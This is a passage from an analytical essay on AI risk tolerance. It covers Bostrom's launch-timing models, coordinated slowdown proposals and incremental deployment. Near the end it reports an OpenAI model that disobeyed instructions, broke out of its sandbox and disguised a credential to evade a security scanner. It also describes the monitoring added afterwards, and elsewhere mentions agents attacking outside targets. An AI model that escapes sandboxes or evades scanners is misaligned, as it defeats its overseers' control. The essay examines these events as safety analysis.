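| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

These cutoffs are break-even points, so a planner who adopts the AI when the risk is exactly at the cutoff gains nothing. If the risk is falling, she should usually wait until it is well below the cutoff.

### What γ leaves out

The parameter γ combines satiation, as with Alice and her bus ticket, and aversion to risk. The planner with γ = 3 looks very cautious about wealth, but she is risk-neutral about the number of lives. To her, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones points this out and adds that many people see the two differently and might want lower cutoffs.

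Buchak's rule separates satiation from risk aversion. If we apply r(p) = p² to total welfare and leave the utility of consumption unchanged, the cutoffs for γ = 2 fall from 4.9% to 2.5% for growth alone, and from 29% to 16% when mortality also halves. A loss weight of 2 gives similar cutoffs of 2.5% and 17%. Risk aversion can therefore reduce the appeal of longer lives, but only if it applies to lives as well as to consumption.

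The planner's concern for future generations can also lead her to take more risk. When γ = 2 and the AI brings infinite consumption at once, discounting the future much less lowers the cutoff from 7% to 3% if lifespans stay the same, because extinction then destroys a more valuable future. But if the AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because the planner gives nearly full weight to every future life and all those lives are longer. In a simpler example, the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept a 50% risk of extinction for that. Someone who sees no benefit in having more people alive at any one time could refuse that risk without changing her attitude to risk in general.

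### The 97% threshold

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure ageing. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, which he calls a person-affecting perspective. In his first model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it.

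Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the prize. If people would live for only another 60 years after a successful launch, it would be 33%.

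Neither kind of risk aversion brings this threshold close to the single-digit cutoffs for economic growth. Under Buchak's rule, it falls to 83% with r(p) = p² and to 75% at a ratio of five to one, which is near the limit she reportedly accepts. With a loss weight of 2, it is 94%, because each person stands to lose 40 years and gain 1,360.

The model includes no outcome worse than death. If a badly designed or badly owned superintelligence could keep people alive in misery, the threshold would fall. Someone averse to bad outcomes would give that possibility extra weight.

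### How long to wait

A launch doesn't have to happen now or never, and safety research may reduce the risk in the meantime. In the next model, people die at a yearly rate m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one, while the risk of catastrophe at launch falls at a continuous rate r. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

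At this point, another year of safety work would save about as many people as would die while they waited. For example, if the launch risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the right moment comes when the risk is 19%. The formula gives these delays in years:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
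| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14 | 14 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 31 | 15 | 4.8 |

Long delays are best only when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast, and waiting is often pointless if it is very slow.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, about a fifth of the people now alive will have died by the best launch date, and the rest will face a 19% chance of dying in the launch. Launching then gives an average life expectancy of 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. Waiting 30 years would cut the risk to 2%, but life expectancy would be 668 years because more than half of today's people would have died by then.

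Old and young people would want different launch dates, which the average doesn't show. With the same starting risk and progress, someone with 10 years left to live would want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off, as many theories of social policy do, would generally favour an earlier launch, because sick and elderly people can't wait for the risk to fall.

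Progress in ordinary medicine would instead favor a longer wait. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 100, the best delay in this example would grow from 9 years to 17. Bostrom also considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might then wait 50 years for a much safer launch, with a lower risk of dying in that time than ten years of waiting carries now.

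### Curvature over years of life

These results treat 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom relaxes this assumption by using a concave function of total life-years, adjusted for quality and discounted over time. Estimates of its curvature from health economics range from about 0.15 to 0.35, and he uses 0.26 in his main test. He reports that the risk at launch is then "somewhat" lower than for a risk-neutral person, but not dramatically lower.

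The effect on the first, now-or-never model is easy to calculate. If utility is proportional to years^(1−γ), launching is better than never launching when x is below

1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ)

The table compares this threshold with the best launch date in the timing model. The timing results use his settings of a 3% yearly discount rate and life twice as good after launch, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

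| Curvature γ | Now-or-never threshold | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| 0.26 | 93% | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 12.4 years | 14% |

His word "somewhat" fits the second row, but the first model is far more sensitive at higher values of γ. Its threshold reaches zero at γ = 1, where immediate death becomes infinitely bad.

Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. A person with γ = 0.26 would refuse it too, but she would accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a doubled life. Many people would surely find that reckless, so 0.26 may be too low for decisions of this kind. If someone would accept at most a 10% chance of death for a doubled life, her γ is about 0.85 and her threshold for launching superintelligence is 42%. If she would accept at most 1%, the threshold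 is 5%. The estimates from health economics don't settle which of these people is typical, since nobody in those studies could expect to live for 1,400 years.

### Why the two models disagree

The two values of γ aren't comparable. In Jones's model, γ applies to a year's consumption, and utility rises in proportion to the number of years. In Bostrom's, γ applies to the total quantity of life. A planner with a γ of 2 in Jones's model is risk-neutral about life-years, and in that respect she is less cautious than one with a γ of 0.26 in Bostrom's.

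Putting the assumptions of one model into the other shows what drives the difference. The following cutoffs all come from the formula for a one-time risk, with γ = 2 and 10% growth under AI:

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy is 100 years with or without AI | 4.9% |
| AI raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years | 29% |
| AI raises life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years | 72% |
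| The same, with no discounting and no births | 97% |

With no discounting and no births, the planner counts only people now alive and gives each of their future years full weight, which is the starting point of the surgery analogy. The cutoff has risen from 5% to 97% even though γ has stayed at 2. So the disagreement comes from how much life the AI might add, how much distant years count, and whether people who would otherwise be born count at all, and it has little to do with each planner's risk aversion.

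### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it widely. He expects a burst of safety progress at that stage, because researchers can finally study the real system and use its abilities in their work. He expects progress to slow as they solve the easier problems.

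An example with invented rates shows why the pause is short. The discount rate is still 3% and life is still twice as good after the launch, but the planner is now risk-neutral. While safety work cuts the risk by 70% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to 3%. When progress slows to 25% a year, that threshold rises to 12%, and at 5% a year it rises to 37%. If a new system starts with a 20% risk and the fastest progress lasts four months, the risk falls to about 13% in that time. Another six months at the 25% rate bring it to 12%, so the planner launches after ten months, although the system is still far from safe.

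The same reasoning can favour faster development in the years before the system exists, if those years produce little safety. This part of the advice is closest to racing. It assumes that a developer who has hurried will then pause, and that rivals will respect the pause or be too far behind to exploit it.

Using test results to decide when to launch can be better than fixing the date in advance. In another version of the model, the new system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, averaging 50%. Researchers run a test each time they cut the risk by a fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, while a failure raises it to about 64%. The developer can then launch early if the system keeps passing and continue the safety work if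 it doesn't. Both very risk-averse and risk-neutral people would want this information, though they might launch after different results. But as Bostrom notes, the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on them.

### People alive now and people to come

The restriction to existing people matters more than any other assumption in these results. Suppose, for illustration, that unless it goes extinct, humanity would continue at its present size for a million years, with or without superintelligence. Extinction would destroy an additional million years of life for each person now alive. If those years count in full, the threshold for launching now instead of never falls from 97% to 1,360/1,001,400, or about 0.14%. Even if each additional year counts only a hundredth as much as a year of an existing person's life, the threshold is about 12%.

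Bostrom acknowledges this restriction in a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He writes that he had planned to analyse the other perspective too, but left it for later work that "might never get done". He adds that an all-things-considered judgement about the best timeline would have to include factors he leaves out.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, rejects this defence. He argues that it lets Bostrom argue for speed and then disown the argument when challenged, and that a researcher is responsible for which analysis he publishes first. Bostrom does write that his models don't imply any policy on their own, but he ends with a slogan about what to do, which a reader could easily take as a recommendation for everyone.

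Häggström's second objection is that most people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. He expects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in order to live to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for each other. He argues that an old person may want to wait for the sake of her grandchildren, while a young person may want to hurry for the sake of his grandparents, so the two concerns may roughly cancel out. But this argument covers only family members who are already alive, and no similar concern offsets a wish for humanity to continue.

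The third objection is about consent. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. This omission matters because people's attitudes to risk differ, while a launch imposes the same gamble on everyone. If half the population would accept a 40% risk and the other half only 1%, an average γ doesn't show what either group has agreed to.

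The models also share a difficulty. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom could instead be read as the expected share of the population that dies. If survivors live 1,400 years, a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone therefore has the same value as one that is certain to kill 97% of people. Both offer an average of 42 years per person, slightly more than the current 40.

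A planner who is risk-averse about the total would treat these two launches differently, but could still accept the one that is certain to kill 97% of people. With r(p) = p², that launch is still worth 42 years per person, while the gamble is worth only 1.3, so the planner would accept the first and refuse the second. Anyone who finds both unacceptable needs another principle, such as a limit on what people may do to some for the benefit of others.

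### Delays that repeat themselves

In the basic timing model, if the best plan today is to wait several years, the best plan after those years is to launch. The rule is to launch when the risk falls to a fixed level, and the risk gets closer to that level every year. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years today and 8.4 years a year from now.

The worry is more serious when utility is concave in life-years. In the example with γ = 0.26, the plan was to wait 8.4 years and launch at a risk of 21%. Suppose the decision-maker repeats the calculation on that date and counts only the years still to come. She again has no guaranteed years ahead, and the first few years are worth the most, so she waits about another year. At a risk of 15% she would still want to wait another month, and at 10% another day. If she reconsidered every day, she would launch about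 seven years later than planned. She can avoid this by committing to the first plan, or by continuing to count the years she has lived since she made it.

Bostrom discusses two other ways a delay could become endless. People often care far more about an immediate danger than a distant one, so each new launch date looks too soon when it arrives. The people in charge may also always be fairly young and healthy, with decades left to live. By the time they are old, younger successors with their own reasons to wait have taken over. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

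### The danger of standing still

In Jones's models, a society that refuses AI is safe from extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) criticises the economic literature for this assumption. If a dangerous technology already exists, stopping progress leaves people exposed to it. Faster development can bring technical solutions sooner. It can also make people richer and so more willing to pay for safety, in which case the risk may first rise with wealth and then fall. The paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers total risk.

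In a presentation of this work, Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk from transition risk. A state risk continues as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, such as a world with large nuclear arsenals. A transition risk comes from the step to something new, such as the launch of a superintelligence. Waiting adds to state risk but may reduce transition risk.

Ordinary mortality is a state risk for each person but not for humanity, since new people replace those who die. This explains much of the disagreement about early deployment. If only humanity's survival matters, and a successful launch ends the state risk, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to m/(m + r), where m is the yearly chance of extinction while waiting and r is the yearly rate at which the launch risk falls. The table again uses a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year,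 with invented extinction rates.

| What counts | Yearly risk while waiting | Risk at the best launch date | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years of people now alive | 2.5% die | 19% | 9 years |
| Humanity's survival | 1% chance of extinction | 9% | 17 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% chance of extinction | 0.9% | 38 years |

Outcome risk aversion can't change the date in the last two rows, because survival and extinction are the only outcomes there. It could change the date only for someone who also cared about something else, such as the people who die during the wait.

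In an earlier version from 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasise that faster development shortens the time spent at each level of technology. Whether this makes a fast pace safer depends on how much rushing adds to the transition risks. Suppose humanity has to get through ten dangerous inventions, and existing dangers carry a 0.5% chance of extinction every year until it has done so. If it takes 50 years and each invention carries a 1% risk, the total risk is 30%. If it takes 25 years and the hurry doubles the risk of each invention, the total is 28%, but if the hurry triples that risk, the total is 35%.

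## A coordinated slowdown

The best delays in Bostrom's model can last several years, but a developer that waits alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. In 2026 several companies, researchers and legislators proposed that the leading developers slow down together.

### The proposals of 2026

The frontier lab employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July feared that AI would soon speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three American state laws on AI safety went further. They wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

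Later that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI had begun to help build its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from such weak models, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

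Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that the second step may need an exemption from competition law. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. The American government has moved more cautiously. It set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends measures similar to the outside evaluation Amodei proposed.

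In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but asks for a law that would require developers to assess risks, accept audits and admit evaluators. Regulators could also block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, which would allow only four to six generations a year even if training took no time.

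Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of this wait. It has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, although smaller research projects continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

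OpenAI wants limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

These proposals would delay development by weeks or months, or at most a year or two. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much longer delay. In this scenario, called Plan A, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan but doesn't predict that it will happen. The treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute campaigns for would go further and stop development.

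### Two firms and a safety threshold

Governments may not need to force companies to slow down if a disaster would ruin the companies too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would restrain themselves.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so one unit is a year of development at full speed. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Whenever the more capable firm is above it, both firms face a yearly probability, called the hazard, of a disaster that ends all their profits for good. The hazard may grow as that firm gets further above the threshold.

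A firm's profit grows at a rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β for each unit of its rival's. If both firms advance together, each firm's profit grows at a rate α − β per unit. Firms discount future profits at a yearly rate r.

Suppose the two firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold. If they pace, they both advance at speed g and never face any danger. Their profits grow by g(α − β) a year, so each firm is worth

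1 / (r − g(α − β))

years of its current profit. If they race, profits grow by the full α − β, but a disaster may end them. With a constant hazard λ, racing is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

If the hazard changes during the race, λ stands for the effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would make racing worth the same. (This λ has nothing to do with the loss weight.) Pacing is at least as good for both firms when its denominator is no larger, which means

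λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

For example, if safety advances half as fast as a racing firm (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.04, both firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing when the hazard is 2% a year or more. With a discount rate of 10%, pacing is worth 12.5 years of profit, while racing is worth 14.3 years at a hazard of 1% and 11.1 years at 3%.

As the prisoner's dilemma shows, a shared gain isn't always enough to make firms cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria, in which neither firm can do better by changing its own plan. Suppose that α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, which keeps the difference at 0.04:

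| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Racing only |
| From 2% to 5% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is again (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that races forever earns at least as much as it would if both raced, because its rival can never overtake it. So if both firms would do better racing than pacing, either can profit by breaking a pacing agreement. At 2% or more, neither firm gains by breaking the agreement, provided that each expects the other to respond to a breach by racing.

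The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, comes from a different choice, in which a leader on the safety threshold can slow down briefly while its rival keeps racing some way behind. For each year at the slower speed, the leader loses (1 − g)α of profit growth and gets nothing back through β, because its rival hasn't slowed, but it avoids the hazard for as long as it stays in front. Above this cutoff, 5% a year, slowing down is worthwhile even against a rival that never does, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

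Between 2% and 5%, the result depends on what each firm expects of the other, much as in the trust dilemma. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing. The leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout.

The firms in this model are risk-neutral and maximise expected profit, so their restraint doesn't require risk aversion or concern for the public. They may also accept a great deal of danger. They race at a constant hazard of 1.9%, even though this makes the chance of disaster 17% over ten years and 61% over fifty. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if firms also counted what a disaster would cost everyone else.

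Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because the firms give up less growth. If safety advanced at 0.9 of full speed, the lower cutoff would fall from 2% to 0.4%. Patience also makes pacing more attractive if the hazard rate rises over time, since a patient firm cares more about the dangerous later years of a race.

An agreement can also come too late. Once the firms are above the safety threshold, their existing systems stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. At a constant hazard of 3%, with the other figures unchanged, the two firms will pause together only if catching up would take less than about 2.6 years. If it would take longer, they keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started earlier.

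Two of the model's assumptions affect how far these results apply to real companies. The first is that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Amodei and Bostrom both expect researchers to learn more from advanced systems than from weak ones. If they are right, a long pause could slow safety work too. The second is that development costs nothing. Real training runs are extremely expensive, so slowing down would save money and be easier than in the model.

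### Progress that rivals can't see

A company can use a powerful model internally long before it releases it. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay L between developing a capability and deploying it publicly. The capability starts to earn money, create danger and become visible to the rival only when it is deployed. A firm that secretly breaks the agreement can therefore race for L years before its rival notices. By then it has a lasting lead of L(1 − g), and its rival can only join the race.

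With the same illustrative figures and a constant hazard, pacing survives only if the delay is no longer than this:

| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 2.1% a year | 5 months |
| 2.5% a year | 2.2 years |
| 3% a year | 4.8 years |
| 5% a year or more | Any delay |

Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. If the danger is below 2%, openness would not help, because the firms prefer racing even when each can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators in the companies as one way to shorten the delay.

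### What risk aversion adds

Suppose, as an extension of the model, that the firms no longer value profit in proportion to its size. Each instead maximises the expected discounted sum of

profit^(1−γ)

where the curvature γ is between 0 and 1. A disaster still has a value of 0. Profit grows exponentially with capability, and raising an exponential to the power 1 − γ multiplies its growth rate by 1 − γ. So α becomes (1 − γ)α and β becomes (1 − γ)β, and both firms do at least as well by pacing when

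λ ≥ (1 − γ)(1 − g)(α − β)

At γ = 0.5, this threshold falls from 2% to 1%, and the upper cutoff falls from 5% to 2.5%. At a hazard of 3%, risk-neutral firms might race or pace, but firms with γ = 0.5 would not settle on racing. They would also be willing to pause for up to 6.9 years while safety caught up, compared with 2.6 years for risk-neutral firms.

This multiplication is exact only if the hazard is constant. If the hazard grows during a race, curvature also gives less weight to the later, more dangerous years, which lowers the effective hazard and offsets part of the change. The method fails when γ is 1 or more, because a profit of zero then becomes infinitely bad.

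It is uncertain how curved a real company's utility function would be. Shareholders who own many companies usually want each one to be close to risk-neutral, since gains at one tend to offset losses at another. But an AI disaster could hit all their holdings at once, which would give them more reason to be cautious.

### When the slowdown fails

In the example with five strategies, the slowdown led to catastrophe only 10% of the time, partly because the agreement was certain to hold. Suppose instead that it works in 70% of cases and fails in the other 30%. The figures are again invented, and the other four strategies keep their old scores. The agreement could fail in four ways:

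- It collapses, and everyone carries on as if the company had stood aside.
- It collapses into a hurried race, with a 60% chance of catastrophe and a 40% chance of a very good future.
- A less careful developer takes the lead, either by cheating or because it never joined. Catastrophe then has a 70% chance and a middling future 30%.
- The people who enforce the agreement gain lasting power that nobody can check. This future is worth 20, where a middling one is worth 50.

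The table gives the slowdown's score and its rank among the five strategies. The last column assumes that results are independent of the baseline, except in the first kind of collapse, which restores the baseline exactly.

| What happens in 30% of cases | Risk neutrality | Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² | Difference-making, loss weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 50 (2nd) | 41 (1st) | −2 (3rd) |
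| Return to the baseline | 47 (3rd) | 33.7 (1st) | −1.4 (3rd) |
| Hurried race | 47 (3rd) | 29.9 (2nd) | −8.6 (4th) |
| Careless developer leads | 39.5 (5th) | 26.2 (2nd) | −18.2 (5th) |
| Unchecked power | 41 (4th) | 29.5 (2nd) | −15.8 (5th) |

The slowdown is still low-variance in a narrow sense. Its variance is 500 when nothing goes wrong and at most about 1,090 in the other rows, compared with 2,475 for the race. But low variance doesn't guarantee a good result. If the agreement were certain to put the careless developer in the lead, its variance would rise only from 500 to 525, while its average value would fall from 50 to 15.

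Someone averse to bad outcomes has to worry about that average. Under Buchak's rule, the slowdown falls just behind the race in two rows and clearly behind it in a third. But with a strongly concave utility function that gives the middling future a utility of 0.9, the slowdown stays first in the first four rows. Its rank in the fifth depends on the utility of living under unchecked power, which many people would put close to that of catastrophe.

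Difference-making gives the oddest result, because the first kind of collapse raises the slowdown's score. In those cases the company has changed nothing, so it has done no harm. But if the agreement breaks up and sets off a race that would not otherwise have happened, or holds back a careful developer that would otherwise have won, the company is responsible for a loss that counts double.

**Collapse.** Fudenberg and Koh show that fear of a race can keep two firms in an agreement when the hazard is moderate. If either firm breaks the agreement, both race forever, so neither wants to break it. But a false alarm could start the race that the threat was meant to prevent. Amodei prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. A developer would have to demonstrate particular safety properties before passing a capability threshold, so there would be no arbitrary date on which everyone starts racing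 again. He also wants compliance to be compulsory, which would make it harder for one company to leave. The measures at his own company, Anthropic, don't yet provide that assurance, because it can end its experiments whenever it likes.

**Evasion.** Amodei regards the embedded evaluators as the main way to verify an agreement. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the present arrangements are strong enough. He supports risk reports but thinks a company could easily game them. He also writes that companies, to protect their intellectual property, haven't given the evaluators the full access they promised. OpenAI has begun to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. This could help rivals compare their progress, though a company that meant to cheat could still withhold its best result.

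Evasion between states is harder to detect, and Amodei accepts that an agreement with an authoritarian government must take into account the possibility of secret violations. How much a violator gains depends partly on the kind of agreement. Even a small hidden project may eventually take the lead if everybody else has stopped completely, but if the others keep advancing at a safe speed, it would have to advance faster than they do, probably with far fewer chips.

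**A less careful developer catches up.** Amodei gives this as one reason against a complete stop, since he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would combine slower development at home with controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and that this objection applies only to a pause that China doesn't join. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country took part. Amodei's other reasons against stopping, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, would still apply to such a pause.

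The same worry exists within one country. Diario TI reports that Amodei considers self-regulation inadequate because, he argues, a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

**Concentration of power.** Any authority that can stop a training run has considerable power over the economy, and established companies might use the rules to keep newcomers out. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who expect that government intervention would mainly protect existing firms' profits. Amodei would apply the rules only to developers at or near the frontier, let American states adopt stricter ones and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. OpenAI says it wants many companies to succeed and rejects a race with a single winner.

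These safeguards don't restrain the regulator itself. Supporters of a slowdown can answer that a race may concentrate power even more, the danger that Katzke and Futerman described. That answer is good against racing but less persuasive against incremental deployment, which may need no new authority of comparable size.

### Pausing from behind

A developer that is far behind may be able to start a slowdown without waiting for an agreement. Suppose it has no chance of winning, second place is worth nothing, and it would prefer its rival's success to a catastrophe. It then gains nothing by continuing. If it stops and lets the leader see this, the leader may feel safe enough to spend time on precautions.

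Pausing can make sense for the developer behind even if the leader probably won't slow down in response. If there is a 30% chance that the leader slows down, and this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, the pause cuts the risk by six points on average, and the developer behind loses nothing by pausing. To respond, the leader has to be able to see whether its rival has resumed and be confident that it could still stay ahead. It would be less confident if its rival might make a breakthrough.

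The conclusion is less secure if the developer might still win. Suppose the developer values its own victory at 100, its rival's at 50 and catastrophe at 0, and the risk of catastrophe is 40% if both carry on and 34% on average if the developer pauses. If w is the developer's chance of coming first when both carry on without a catastrophe, carrying on is worth 0.6 × (100w + 50(1 − w)) = 30 + 30w. Pausing is worth 0.66 × 50 = 33. A risk-neutral developer therefore pauses if w is below 10%.

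Aversion to bad outcomes raises this limit to 24% with a square-root utility function and to 46% under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p². A loss weight also raises it. Pausing is roughly standing aside, so it is the baseline, and carrying on is the action that might do harm. Suppose that carrying on causes a catastrophe in the 6% of cases where a pause would have prevented one, and otherwise changes only who wins. A developer with a loss weight of 2 pauses if w is below 20%.

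Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts the opposite behaviour. The firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader may wait for it, and slowing down would make the leader less willing to wait. The two arguments differ mainly because coming second is still profitable in their model. A laggard that can sell a slightly worse product has a reason to keep going unless it believes that the first superintelligence will leave its rivals with nothing.

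## Incremental deployment and the wish to make a difference

A developer that can't persuade its rivals to slow down can still release its own systems in small steps. Incremental deployment needs no treaty, and people get some of the benefits along the way.

### The case for small steps

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends incremental deployment by contrasting two views of progress. The company used to expect AGI to arrive in a single jump from toy problems to world-changing abilities. If that were right, developers could learn little about AGI's dangers from today's models. They could only practise for its arrival by treating weak systems with more caution than seemed necessary, as OpenAI did when it first withheld its early language model GPT-2. OpenAI now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next system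 safe is to learn from the current one.

On this view, releasing systems lets the company learn how people use and misuse them, and gives society time to adapt. OpenAI's earlier statement *Our approach to AI safety* adds that people are easier to bring into the debate about a system once they have used it.

The argument assumes that failures appear early, stay small and can be corrected before the next step. If so, even a risk-neutral developer has reason to prefer small steps to one large release, because each step helps it decide whether to take the next. But OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a future model's risks outweighed its benefits, the company might confine it to controlled settings or trusted users, or release only the tools it had developed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, calls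 OpenAI's document strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagrees with several of them.

### A model withdrawn and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of correction between deployment steps. The company had built a model that could work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of the model under monitoring.

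Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way round it. In one test, OpenAI told it to report its results only on the company's chat service, but the public benchmark's instructions asked entrants to submit their results to a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its entry. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner.

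OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task, because a series of steps can be harmful even when each looks acceptable. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards.

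This is evidence that a developer can find a problem in limited use and fix it, but it comes from the developer and includes no failure rates. A replay also doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour.

Even here, the three assumptions held only in part. The failures were discovered early, but the model had stated in its comments and reasoning that it was evading the scanner. A model that concealed its intentions would have given less warning. The damage stayed small because the model had published a harmless trick for training language models. OpenAI couldn't take the trick back. It quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model.

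The repair also covered only one model, and by September OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable ones.

### When no warning comes

Yudkowsky's claim that people must succeed on the first serious attempt directly contradicts OpenAI's argument. If a system behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction, a long record of harmless releases is little evidence of what it will do then. OpenAI itself expects that failures its tests miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer tasks.

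Small steps don't reduce this danger by themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer releases ten systems in turn, each with a 5% chance of containing a flaw that will cause a catastrophe unless someone fixes it. If nobody finds these flaws, the total risk is 40%. Now suppose that six months of testing and limited use are enough to fix 90% of the flaws that give warning, and that shorter periods fix proportionately fewer of those that remain.

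| Time between releases | Total risk if every flaw gives warning | Total risk if half give none |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 5% | 24% |
| Three months | 15% | 28% |
| One month | 29% | 35% |
| No time | 40% | 40% |

In the last column, even unlimited time between releases would leave a 22% risk.

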